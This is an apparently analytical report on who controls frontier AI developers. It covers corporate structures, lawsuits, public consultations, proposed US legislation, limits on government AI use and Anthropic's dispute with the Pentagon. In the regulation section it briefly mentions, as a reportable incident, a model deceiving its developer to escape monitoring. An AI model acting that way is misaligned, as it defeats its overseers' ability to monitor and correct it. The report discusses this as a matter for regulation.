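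Vacancies can also change who controls the board. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust had become a majority of the board. One of them resigned in May, and the trust had still not filled the seat in late October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that the chief executive broke most ties under the company's rules before it went public. So for at least five months, the trust's directors could not have won a straight vote against Amodei's side.

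According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trust can advise but cannot make day-to-day decisions or set strategy. The company must warn it before certain major steps. The law scholar Kevin Frazier called choosing the five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model. OpenAI's Foundation therefore has more direct power to stop a release, while Anthropic's trustees have less to gain from allowing one.

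A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trust's designers included this option in case the experiment failed, and they made the required majority grow over time. If the threshold were 75% of all votes and the founders' special share counted towards it, the founders would need only about half of the public shareholders' votes to reach it, and nobody could reach it without the founders.

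*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post written before the company went public, raises the concern that an agreement like the trust's could leave trustees with little practical power even if its drafters meant well. The agreement was still private in early October 2026, when loops called on Anthropic to publish it. Without it, outsiders could not tell how large a majority was needed to overrule the trustees.

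### Google, Meta and xAI

The other leading developers have no comparable body. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half the votes. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021. At Meta, Zuckerberg is chair and chief executive and holds about 60% of the votes. Musk controls SpaceX, which merged with xAI in 2026.

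| Developer | Who chooses most directors | Who could overrule the chief executive on a release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation's safety committee, or the board |
| Anthropic | The trust, with limits on one seat | The board |
| Google DeepMind | Page and Brin, if they vote together | Alphabet's management and board |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | The board, but Zuckerberg could replace it |
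| xAI | Musk | Nobody inside the company without Musk's agreement |

Founder control can help safety, because a founder who cannot lose the company can delay a profitable model when investors want it released. But the founder can also release a dangerous model when everyone else wants to delay, and the public cannot tell in advance which will happen. A company's public purpose also means little if its owner can abandon it. Musk's xAI began as a public benefit corporation but gave up that status in 2024, which went largely unnoticed until the following year.

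### Lawsuits and stock-market listings

Courts can overrule a chief executive if someone with the right to sue brings a case in time. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated to it, sued, claiming that its leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose. He wanted the court to remove Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and dismantle the for-profit business. Ruwitch (2026) reported that OpenAI and Microsoft could also have had to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion.

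In May 2026 the jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The judge said there was so much evidence for this finding that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot", according to Fortune (2026). The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reports that the jurors answered only questions about timing and never considered whether OpenAI had done anything wrong. The verdict therefore did not establish that OpenAI's reorganisation was lawful. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk was trying to slow down a competitor, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. Musk said he would appeal.

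Few other people can sue to enforce a developer's mission. Delaware lets shareholders of a public benefit corporation sue its directors for failing to weigh the public purpose if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million. Before Anthropic's listing, its critics would have needed a stake worth nearly $30 billion at the offering price. They now need only $2 million in shares, or about 24,000 shares at that price. They would probably still lose, because directors meet this duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and make a decision that some sensible person could approve. A town that lost its electricity because of the power-grid model could not sue on this basis unless it owned enough shares.

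Going public also forced Anthropic to disclose more about how it is run, but gave its new shareholders little say. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for the listing, describes it as a "controlled company", a status that exempts it from some of Nasdaq's rules on independent directors. The founders received extra voting power for the first time, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Lichtenberg quotes the filing's warning that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

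This protects Anthropic from shareholders who want it to take more risks, and also from those who want it to take fewer, such as a pension fund. The share price can also influence decisions without any votes. If delaying a model cut Anthropic's value by 10% from its first-day close, shareholders would lose $175 billion, and many of them are the employees whose votes could decide the balance of the board. OpenAI will face similar pressure if it lists its shares in 2027, although the Foundation would still appoint its directors.

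### Rules against helping anyone seize power

Developers can also train a model to refuse certain orders, whoever gives them. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants the model to behave. One of its few absolute rules forbids Claude from helping any person or group, including Anthropic, to seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the armed forces or the economy. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse such requests as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

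The constitution gives Claude three tests for judging whether someone is gaining power legitimately: whether they are using fair means, such as winning an election, rather than fraud or coercion; whether courts, voters and the press can still hold them to account; and whether they are acting openly.

These tests are sensible, but Claude may not have the information to apply them. Suppose a governing party wants to keep opposition supporters from voting. One official asks Claude which 400 polling stations would be cheapest to close, another asks for a new bus timetable, and a third asks for a press release about the savings. Each request looks harmless, and Claude may receive them in separate conversations. A human official who overheard colleagues discussing the plan would be more likely to recognise it.

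OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. The versions it published in late 2025 ruled out using its models for persecution, mass surveillance or eroding participation in civic processes. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including human agency, while keeping the power to set firm limits on what its models do.

Both companies write these rules and can change them. They can also train other models under different rules, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of its specialised models do not fully fit the constitution. This is a serious gap, because a government planning to seize power would probably want a specialised military or surveillance model. The rules would bind the companies more firmly if changing them required the consent of the Foundation's committee or Anthropic's trust, and if outside inspectors could test every model, including those the companies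 keep private.

### Asking the public

OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked members of the public how their models should behave, but in these consultations the company decides what to do with the answers. People outside the company would have authority only if it had to carry out their decisions and someone could enforce them.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran one of the most thorough consultations. About 1,000 Americans used an online platform called Polis to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions, contributing 1,127 statements and casting 38,252 votes. The researchers kept statements supported by people who otherwise disagreed, turned them into a set of principles, and trained a small model on them. For comparison, they trained a second model on Anthropic's own principles.

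About half of the public's ideas overlapped with Anthropic's, but the public put more emphasis on impartiality and on making AI accessible to disabled people. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who tried both found them equally helpful and harmless. Their answers also reflected about the same political views. But the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias in all nine social categories tested, such as age, race and disability.

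The experiment showed that members of the public can write usable rules without making a model less capable. But by keeping only statements with broad support, the method left out the most divisive questions, such as whether AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty. Somebody still has to settle those questions, and in this case Anthropic did. It kept its own principles, although it later added one of the public's, on disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3.

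In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to develop democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. It said from the start that the results would not be binding. One team asked 500 Americans what a chatbot should consider when responding to divisive requests, such as one for advice about abortion. Participants then judged which of the collected values were wisest. About 89% felt well represented by the process, and a similar share considered the result fair even if their own value was not chosen as the wisest.

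In 2025, OpenAI asked just over 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank possible answers to sensitive questions and explain their choices. Their rankings mostly agreed with OpenAI's Model Spec. Where they did not, OpenAI drafted changes to the document, then adopted some and rejected or postponed others. This gave participants some influence over a document that OpenAI uses, but OpenAI chose the questions and had the final say on every change.

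Later that year, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum on AI agents for several companies, including Meta and Cohere. Participants in the United States and India read briefing materials, discussed them in small groups and questioned experts. They were more comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks than with agents handling medical or financial matters. Unlike a quick poll, this method gives people time to form a considered opinion, but the companies did not have to follow the participants' advice.

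Facebook, now Meta, once gave its users a binding vote on changes to its rules, but with a turnout requirement that was almost impossible to meet. In 2009, it promised to obey the result if 30% of active users took part. In December 2012, about 88% of voters opposed a set of changes that included ending the voting system. Only about 670,000 people voted, when roughly 300 million were needed, so Facebook made the changes anyway.

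A randomly chosen panel would avoid the problem of turnout. An AI company could promise, in a contract that a court could enforce, not to weaken its rules against seizing power unless such a panel agreed. In an emergency, it could change a rule at once and ask the panel to confirm the change within 90 days. The company would still have to decide whom the panel should represent. If a panel of 1,000 reflected the world's population, only about 41 members would be American, and the US government might not accept that for a technology it considers vital to national security. If all the members were American, the panel would exclude most of the people the rules are meant to protect.

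## Government regulation of AI developers

Panels, trusts and foundations restrain only the companies that have agreed to them. A government can regulate every developer in its territory, but government control is not always democratic. Oversight is democratic if the regulator gets its authority from a law passed by elected legislators, it publishes the reasons for its decisions, and courts can overturn those decisions. The regulator must also be able to stop a company, since otherwise it can only give advice.

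The US government showed in June 2026 that it could stop a company, when it ordered Anthropic to restrict Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But the terms for lifting the order looked more like a private bargain than a published rule. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could restore the restrictions if circumstances changed, a condition so vague that a court would struggle to apply it. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* cites reports that officials had also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, to stop publishing its evaluations.

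Suppose an official dislikes how a model describes the president and orders its developer to withdraw it, citing national security. If the law lists the permitted grounds for such an order and requires published test results, the developer can ask a judge whether the results support the order on those grounds. Without these rules, the developer has to negotiate, and changing the model's answers may be the easiest way to get the order lifted.

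### Anthropic's framework

Amodei wants governments to treat frontier models like aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify before airlines can fly them. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) set out how this might work:

1. The rules cover a developer if it trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.
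2. The developer tests its models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. It publishes results when it releases a more capable model, and a report on its overall risks every six months.
3. An evaluator with no financial interest in the developer examines the models and an unredacted copy of the risk report, then publishes its own assessment.
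4. A government agency checks whether the developer has skipped a step, chosen an unqualified or biased evaluator, or given the evaluator too little time or access. It also checks whether the developer or the evaluator has found a significant risk of catastrophe that remains despite the safeguards.
5. If the agency finds any of these problems, it can seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixes the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use.

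Anthropic recommends the first three steps but offers the last two as one possible approach, and says that governments could start with something lighter.

It also suggests several safeguards against political favouritism. The agency might have to sue a developer rather than punish it directly, though it could still issue temporary orders in an emergency. It could act only on the problems listed in step 4, not on its own view of the risk. It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and a developer could get a fast hearing in court. If the agency blocked one company's model but allowed a similar one from a company owned by a friend of the president, the first company could use the published evaluations of both models to prove unequal treatment.

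Because the agency is forbidden to use its own judgement, it could not act if government scientists found a danger that the developer and the evaluator had both missed. This makes the evaluator's opinion very important, and under Anthropic's basic plan the developer chooses the evaluator. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a similar set of proposals, counts roughly five frontier developers. An evaluator that earned equal fees from all five would lose a fifth of its income if a harsh report led one of them to leave.

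Anthropic recognises this danger and suggests paying evaluators from a common fund and assigning them at random in the most important cases. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that because there are so few developers, the government might test models faster and more independently itself. But it warns that the agency's staff and tools limit how strong a testing requirement can be.

Anthropic's plan is also weaker than aviation rules, because it does not require an independent evaluation before each release. A developer could publish its risk report in January and release a stronger model in February with only its own test results, and the evaluator's next review might not come until the summer. The plan's four risks do not include concentration of power, so the agency could not block a model solely for giving its developer too much power over everyone else.

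OpenAI's April paper also called for audits of the most advanced models and for companies to report incidents to a public authority, including near misses, which give a warning before anyone gets hurt. Anthropic's list of reportable incidents includes some near misses, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. OpenAI presented its proposals as early ideas, whereas under Anthropic's proposal, companies would have 15 days to report an incident and would face fines if they didn't. But Anthropic's proposal would exempt these reports from public-records laws, so voters might never learn about an incident that the regulator had handled badly.

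### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress had put forward three major bills on frontier AI by early December 2026, none of which has become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet* and consider the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, the strongest. That bill is the only one for which they describe a new liability rule.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
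|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Regulator | A new one in the Commerce Department | A new one in the Commerce Department | A new one in the Commerce Department |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Power to block | The government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | The commerce secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
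| Liability | No new rule described | No new rule described | Developers are liable for unintended actions their models take against others |
| State law | Stronger state laws stay in force | Stronger state laws stay in force | Stronger state laws stay in force |

In the power-grid example, Anthropic's framework would let the developer release the model at once and publish its own test results the same day. The MONITOR Act would require the developer to wait for approval before release. The SAFE draft would require government evaluators to test the model before the company's own staff could put it to use.

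The SAFE draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve and require human oversight of AI research, so it could in effect ban fully automated research. But most of the draft's measures, other than the power to issue emergency orders, would take 18 months to start. Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 in seven months, so developers could release two or three more generations of models before the main rules applied.

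In September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen wrote to Senate leaders. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), mainly called for binding safety standards set by the government instead of companies, mandatory independent audits, and the preservation of stronger state laws. The SAFE draft comes close to meeting all three demands, while the FRONTIER Act does not meet the first.

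All three bills would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which set the terms for restoring access to Fable 5 and whose head the president can fire at will. A law would still improve on the present arrangement, in which the White House decides much of this alone. Its SI Force, for example, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect turn the administration's current approach into law, which would let Congress define when officials may refuse approval.

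California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes similar laws in New York and Illinois. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission can fine them or order a model off the market.

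The FRONTIER Act came from a wider bill whose June draft would have overridden many state AI laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged that draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because of the override. The version introduced in July would have displaced only new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. Trahan's revised bill would leave stronger state laws in place, but it no longer has the formal support of Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the July version with her. The SAFE draft is now the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but President Trump could still veto a bill.

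### Do developers ask for rules that suit them?

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry shapes the rules or the regulator to suit itself, and it can happen without bribery. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX because they knew the aircraft best. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator would also depend on the companies' expertise, so aviation, which Amodei compares to AI, offers both a model for regulation and an example of this risk.

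Developers' requests for regulation are hard to interpret. OpenAI supported licences for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Two years later, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers should have to prove their safeguards are adequate before exceeding agreed limits on capability. Such shifts might reflect changes in the risks or in a company's commercial position. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, welcomes the companies' calls for regulation but wants the law to require independent monitors at every company. That response is sensible, because a company's selfish reasons for supporting a good rule don't make the rule worse.

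A company's private lobbying is more informative than its public statements. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court an imminent risk of catastrophe, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). It would not require evaluators to have a licence, and it would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

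The leaked bill was also weaker than Anthropic's own public framework. In June, the company had suggested letting the agency act on a significant risk and requiring an "imminent" risk only for emergency orders. If tests showed that criminals could probably use a model to shut down a power grid within a year, the risk would be significant, but a judge might not consider it imminent. The company had also said Congress should not override state law unless the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework.

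Some of the criticism of the bill's threshold, 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, was less fair. The threshold describes how much harm a model could do, so the government would not have to wait for 50 people to die. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk with the same two numbers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* drew attention to the threshold, and Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that critics accused technology firms of dictating an acceptable body count.

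Anthropic replied that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The company could also argue that a weaker bill had a better chance of passing. Its critics would say that legislators tend not to ask for more than a leading developer's draft contains. Amodei's November principles, which include placing evaluators inside companies, were tougher than the leaked bill. A revised bill that matched them would be good evidence that the October text was a mistake or a bargaining position.

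### Money in elections

Developers and their investors also try to influence who writes the laws. Leading the Future, a political group founded in August 2025, said it raised $125 million that year. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. The group wants a single set of federal rules. It says different rules in each state would slow American companies down and help China. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress.

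Supporters of AI safeguards have industry money too. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic said that good regulation would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself. Brad Carson, a former congressman who helped found the Public First groups, also co-founded Americans for Responsible Innovation, which published the September letter to the Senate. The letter's demands could still be right, and they are tougher on developers than Anthropic's leaked bill was. But voters who hear the two sides argue about AI policy may not realise that people who profit from AI are funding both.

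These sums are small compared with what the companies have at stake. Leading the Future's $125 million equals 0.01% of OpenAI's reported valuation. If a strict law would cut that valuation by 1%, or $12.5 billion, the company's owners would gain from spending $125 million against it as long as the spending lowered the law's chance of passing by more than one percentage point. Hashim and colleagues expect spending on AI in the 2028 elections to far exceed what the two sides spent in the 2026 midterms.

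Critics described OpenAI's April paper as cover for "regulatory nihilism". They suspected the company of publishing attractive ideas while resisting actual laws. OpenAI described the paper as the start of a discussion and invited responses. The paper's call for audits is evidence against the critics' suspicion, but OpenAI's lobbying against a California safety bill supports it. Brockman's position is especially hard to judge because he has funded a campaign against state regulation but also signed OpenAI's November call for standards to keep people in control of superintelligence. These actions are consistent if he wants strict federal rules, so his group's response to the SAFE draft will be better evidence of his position than either one.

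### Large firms and small ones

Strict rules could protect large developers by making it too expensive to compete with them. Suppose audits, reports and extra security cost $20 million a year. That is 0.04% of OpenAI's $50 billion in yearly revenue, but all the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million. This is a strong argument against applying the same rules to every developer, but exempting small companies would largely answer it. Anthropic's framework would exempt the start-up unless it spent more than $1 billion a year on research. A company just over the framework's $500 million revenue threshold would pay 4% of its revenue, which would be a burden but probably wouldn't put it out of business.

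Thresholds can also exempt the wrong companies. The June draft in Congress covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* points out that this would exempt a well-funded laboratory without revenue, such as Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence. Anthropic's spending test would cover some of these laboratories, but not one that spent $900 million a year. Anthropic also expects dangerous models to need less computation over time, and suggests that a threshold based on what models can do might eventually make more sense.

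Open-weight models are harder to regulate because a developer cannot recall published weights. A cautious regulator might therefore refuse to approve them. That would remove a danger, but it would also remove competition that keeps prices down. In the earlier example of the $100,000 job, banning the open model could raise the leading developer's margin from $10,000 back towards $95,000. A ban would also make users more dependent on a few companies, although Chinese developers could still publish weights abroad.

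Liability can have a similar effect. A $2 billion judgment would bankrupt a developer worth $500 million, but it would equal only about 0.1% of Anthropic's value as of the end of its first day of trading. The smaller company might also struggle to raise money or buy insurance. Exempting it from liability would leave its victims to bear the loss, so requiring insurance in proportion to the danger a model poses would be fairer than an exemption based on company size.

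Rules that apply only to public release could concentrate power even if complying with them cost nothing. While a regulator spent three months deciding whether to approve a model, its developer could use it for research, trading or lobbying, and nobody else would have anything as good. The SAFE draft addresses this by requiring tests before a company uses a model internally. Government evaluators inside the company would also know the model existed, which would make it harder for insiders to exploit it secretly.

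A strict law could therefore make the AI market more concentrated while making the companies in it less powerful. Three developers that a regulator can inspect and stop might have less power over the public than ten that it cannot. The three would probably also earn higher profits, because they would have fewer competitors. Limiting those profits would take a tax, price regulation or public ownership, since a safety regulator would judge whether a model was dangerous, not whether its price was fair.

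## Limits on what governments may do with AI

A government with a regulator strong enough to stop an AI developer also runs the police, the tax office and the army. If it uses AI for its own work, it could escape oversight by courts, legislators and journalists, even without planning a coup. Suppose an immigration agency uses AI to issue 200,000 deportation orders in a day, and one person in ten appeals. A court that hears 50 appeals a day would need 400 working days to hear them all. Even if the agency followed every rule, it could deport many of those who appealed before a judge read their cases.

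In his June 2026 essay, Amodei proposed four limits on what governments may do with AI. Anthropic was then suing the Pentagon in a dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance, and the proposals supported its position. They are still worth considering because they would apply to every supplier.

### Amodei's four proposals

The first proposal, from Amodei, would require autonomous weapons, and any systems that coordinate them, to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers. A court or legal panel might hold an off switch, or developers might train the weapons to seek out and obey legitimate authority. The main US rule, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, requires realistic testing and "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not ban weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. Because the directive is only department policy,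 the Pentagon can change it without asking Congress.

Both versions are hard to build. An enemy could try to steal or imitate the signal that turns the weapons off. If drones stop whenever they lose radio contact, an enemy can disable them by jamming the radio link, but if they keep operating, a rogue commander can cut the link and keep fighting. As a compromise, the drones could be made to stop unless several independent officials renewed their permission every day. Training a weapon to obey legitimate authority would not help much if the president and the Supreme Court disagreed about who had that authority.

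Amodei's second proposal is to ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States. The Posse Comitatus Act limits the military's role in policing, but the Insurrection Act lets a president send in troops to suppress unrest. Neither law stops police forces from using such weapons. Amodei accepts that democracies may need autonomous weapons against foreign enemies but sees no justification for using them against Americans.

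This is the easiest of the four proposals to defend, but legislators would have to define the weapons carefully. A system that protects a stadium from explosive drones has to fire within seconds, so the ban should probably allow automatic fire at aircraft with nobody aboard. It should not allow software to choose a suspect and aim a gun, leaving an officer two seconds to press a button. The ban should also stop domestic agencies from buying the weapons, because a ban on use alone would be easy to break in a crisis if the police already owned them.

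The third proposal would stop the government from avoiding privacy law by buying personal data. Since the Supreme Court's 2018 decision in *Carpenter v. United States*, police have generally needed a warrant to get a week of someone's location records from a phone company. But agencies can buy similar data from brokers, who collect it from phone apps and other sources. In 2024, the House of Representatives passed a bill to close this gap, but it did not become law.

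Letting governments buy personal data without a warrant is more dangerous with AI, which makes the data cheap to analyse. Spending an hour on each of the 340 million US residents would take 170,000 analysts a full year. A model that read 20,000 tokens about each person, at $1 per million tokens, could do it for $6.8 million. Banning governments from buying the data would not be enough, because a broker could keep the data, run the model itself and sell the government a list of people who had attended a protest. The law would also have to cover buying conclusions drawn from the data, while still letting police get a warrant to look for a kidnapped child.

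Finally, Amodei wants anyone facing adverse government action to have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. The Sixth Amendment guarantees a lawyer in criminal cases, and the government must pay for one if a poor defendant faces prison. People fighting deportation, a tax bill or the loss of benefits usually have no right to a publicly funded lawyer, and no general rule entitles them to AI as capable as the government's.

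A right to use a model equal to the government's would need to include a compute budget, because a tax office could spend $5,000 of compute on its case against a bakery that could afford only $50. The government could also hide which model it had used, or use one like Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic restricts because it could help hackers. A court could let the bakery's lawyer use that restricted model under supervision. AI companies would profit from this proposal, because they could sell to both sides of a case.

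OpenAI has also set limits for government customers. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. Amodei's four proposals do not cover the third. OpenAI's red lines are conditions of sale, so they do not bind a government that buys AI from another supplier.

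### Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military use already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

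According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not anticipated AI. Anthropic said in its legal complaint, quoted in the post *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*, that it had never tested Claude for autonomous warfare or surveillance. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

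On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The first threat implied that Claude was a danger to national security, although the second implied that it was essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that companies doing business with the military could not do business with Anthropic. In early March, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

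In a four-page memo setting out the Pentagon's reasons, Under Secretary Emil Michael argued that Anthropic could change how Claude behaved during a war, that it had become hostile in the press, and that it wanted to approve military operations. On the last point, he later said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a red line. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Press reports in the court record linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

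The government's best argument is that a commander who needs permission in real time should not have to depend on a company executive answering the phone. Its argument that Anthropic could change Claude during a war is much weaker, because Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or alter a model already running on the Pentagon's systems.

### Two courts and two laws

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Hegseth had designated Anthropic under a law concerning sabotage by an "adversary", and Lin found that Anthropic did not fit this description. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting Anthropic of sabotage. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully punished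 Anthropic for its criticism and denied it a fair process. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to make contractors cut all ties with Anthropic, but she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026). The 2018 law it applied covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to disrupt or deny its use. The majority noted that Claude's restrictions had blocked government users' requests more than once. It accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why" (quoted in Bot Mutiny). Although Anthropic could not change a running model, it would train the versions that replaced it.

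The two courts could reach different results on the designations because the laws define a risk differently, but they also disagreed about the government's motive. The appeals court thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation. That would explain why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not why Hegseth tried to stop military contractors from using it even for unrelated work, such as a boot supplier's accounting. The Justice Department later told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

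Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the 2018 law covered deceptive acts, not a supplier's open enforcement of its own terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. This is a serious problem with the majority's reading, because most software companies restrict how customers use their products and release new versions, and a defence secretary could therefore call almost any of them a risk. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, one of the majority judges called AI "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, but that applies equally to Anthropic's competitors.

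On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words suggested that Congress had different threats in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Until a court overturns the September ruling, the Pentagon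 can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. It accepted "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had rejected, but added limits. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* found the agreement perplexing, because OpenAI's first two red lines looked the same as the demands that had sunk Anthropic's deal. The two companies' contract language differs more than their stated red lines do.

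| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's contract |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Where the model runs | On systems that Anthropic cannot reach | In the cloud, with safety software that OpenAI runs |
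| Company's role during use | None | OpenAI updates the safety software, and its staff help the government |

OpenAI's wording on weapons is weaker, because Pentagon policy does not require a person to approve every attack. OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies in force at signing, so later changes would not loosen it. It also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device itself, which the contract does not allow. But a drone with a good radio link could receive its targets from a model in a distant data centre, so this protection depends partly on OpenAI's safety software and staff.

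The contract closes the data-broker gap in surveillance limits for one supplier, OpenAI. The company added that language on 2 March, three days after signing, along with an assurance that agencies like the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. The word "intentionally" could still allow an analyst to search a foreigner's messages and collect Americans' replies. Neither company's red lines on surveillance protect people outside the United States.

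OpenAI also kept far more technical control than Anthropic had. If the Pentagon's main fear was that a supplier might interfere during a war, OpenAI's contract should have worried it more. The Pentagon could answer that it trusted OpenAI because OpenAI had accepted its main term. Even so, the comparison suggests that the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed mostly about who had the final say over lawful uses, not about sabotage. OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not receive the label.

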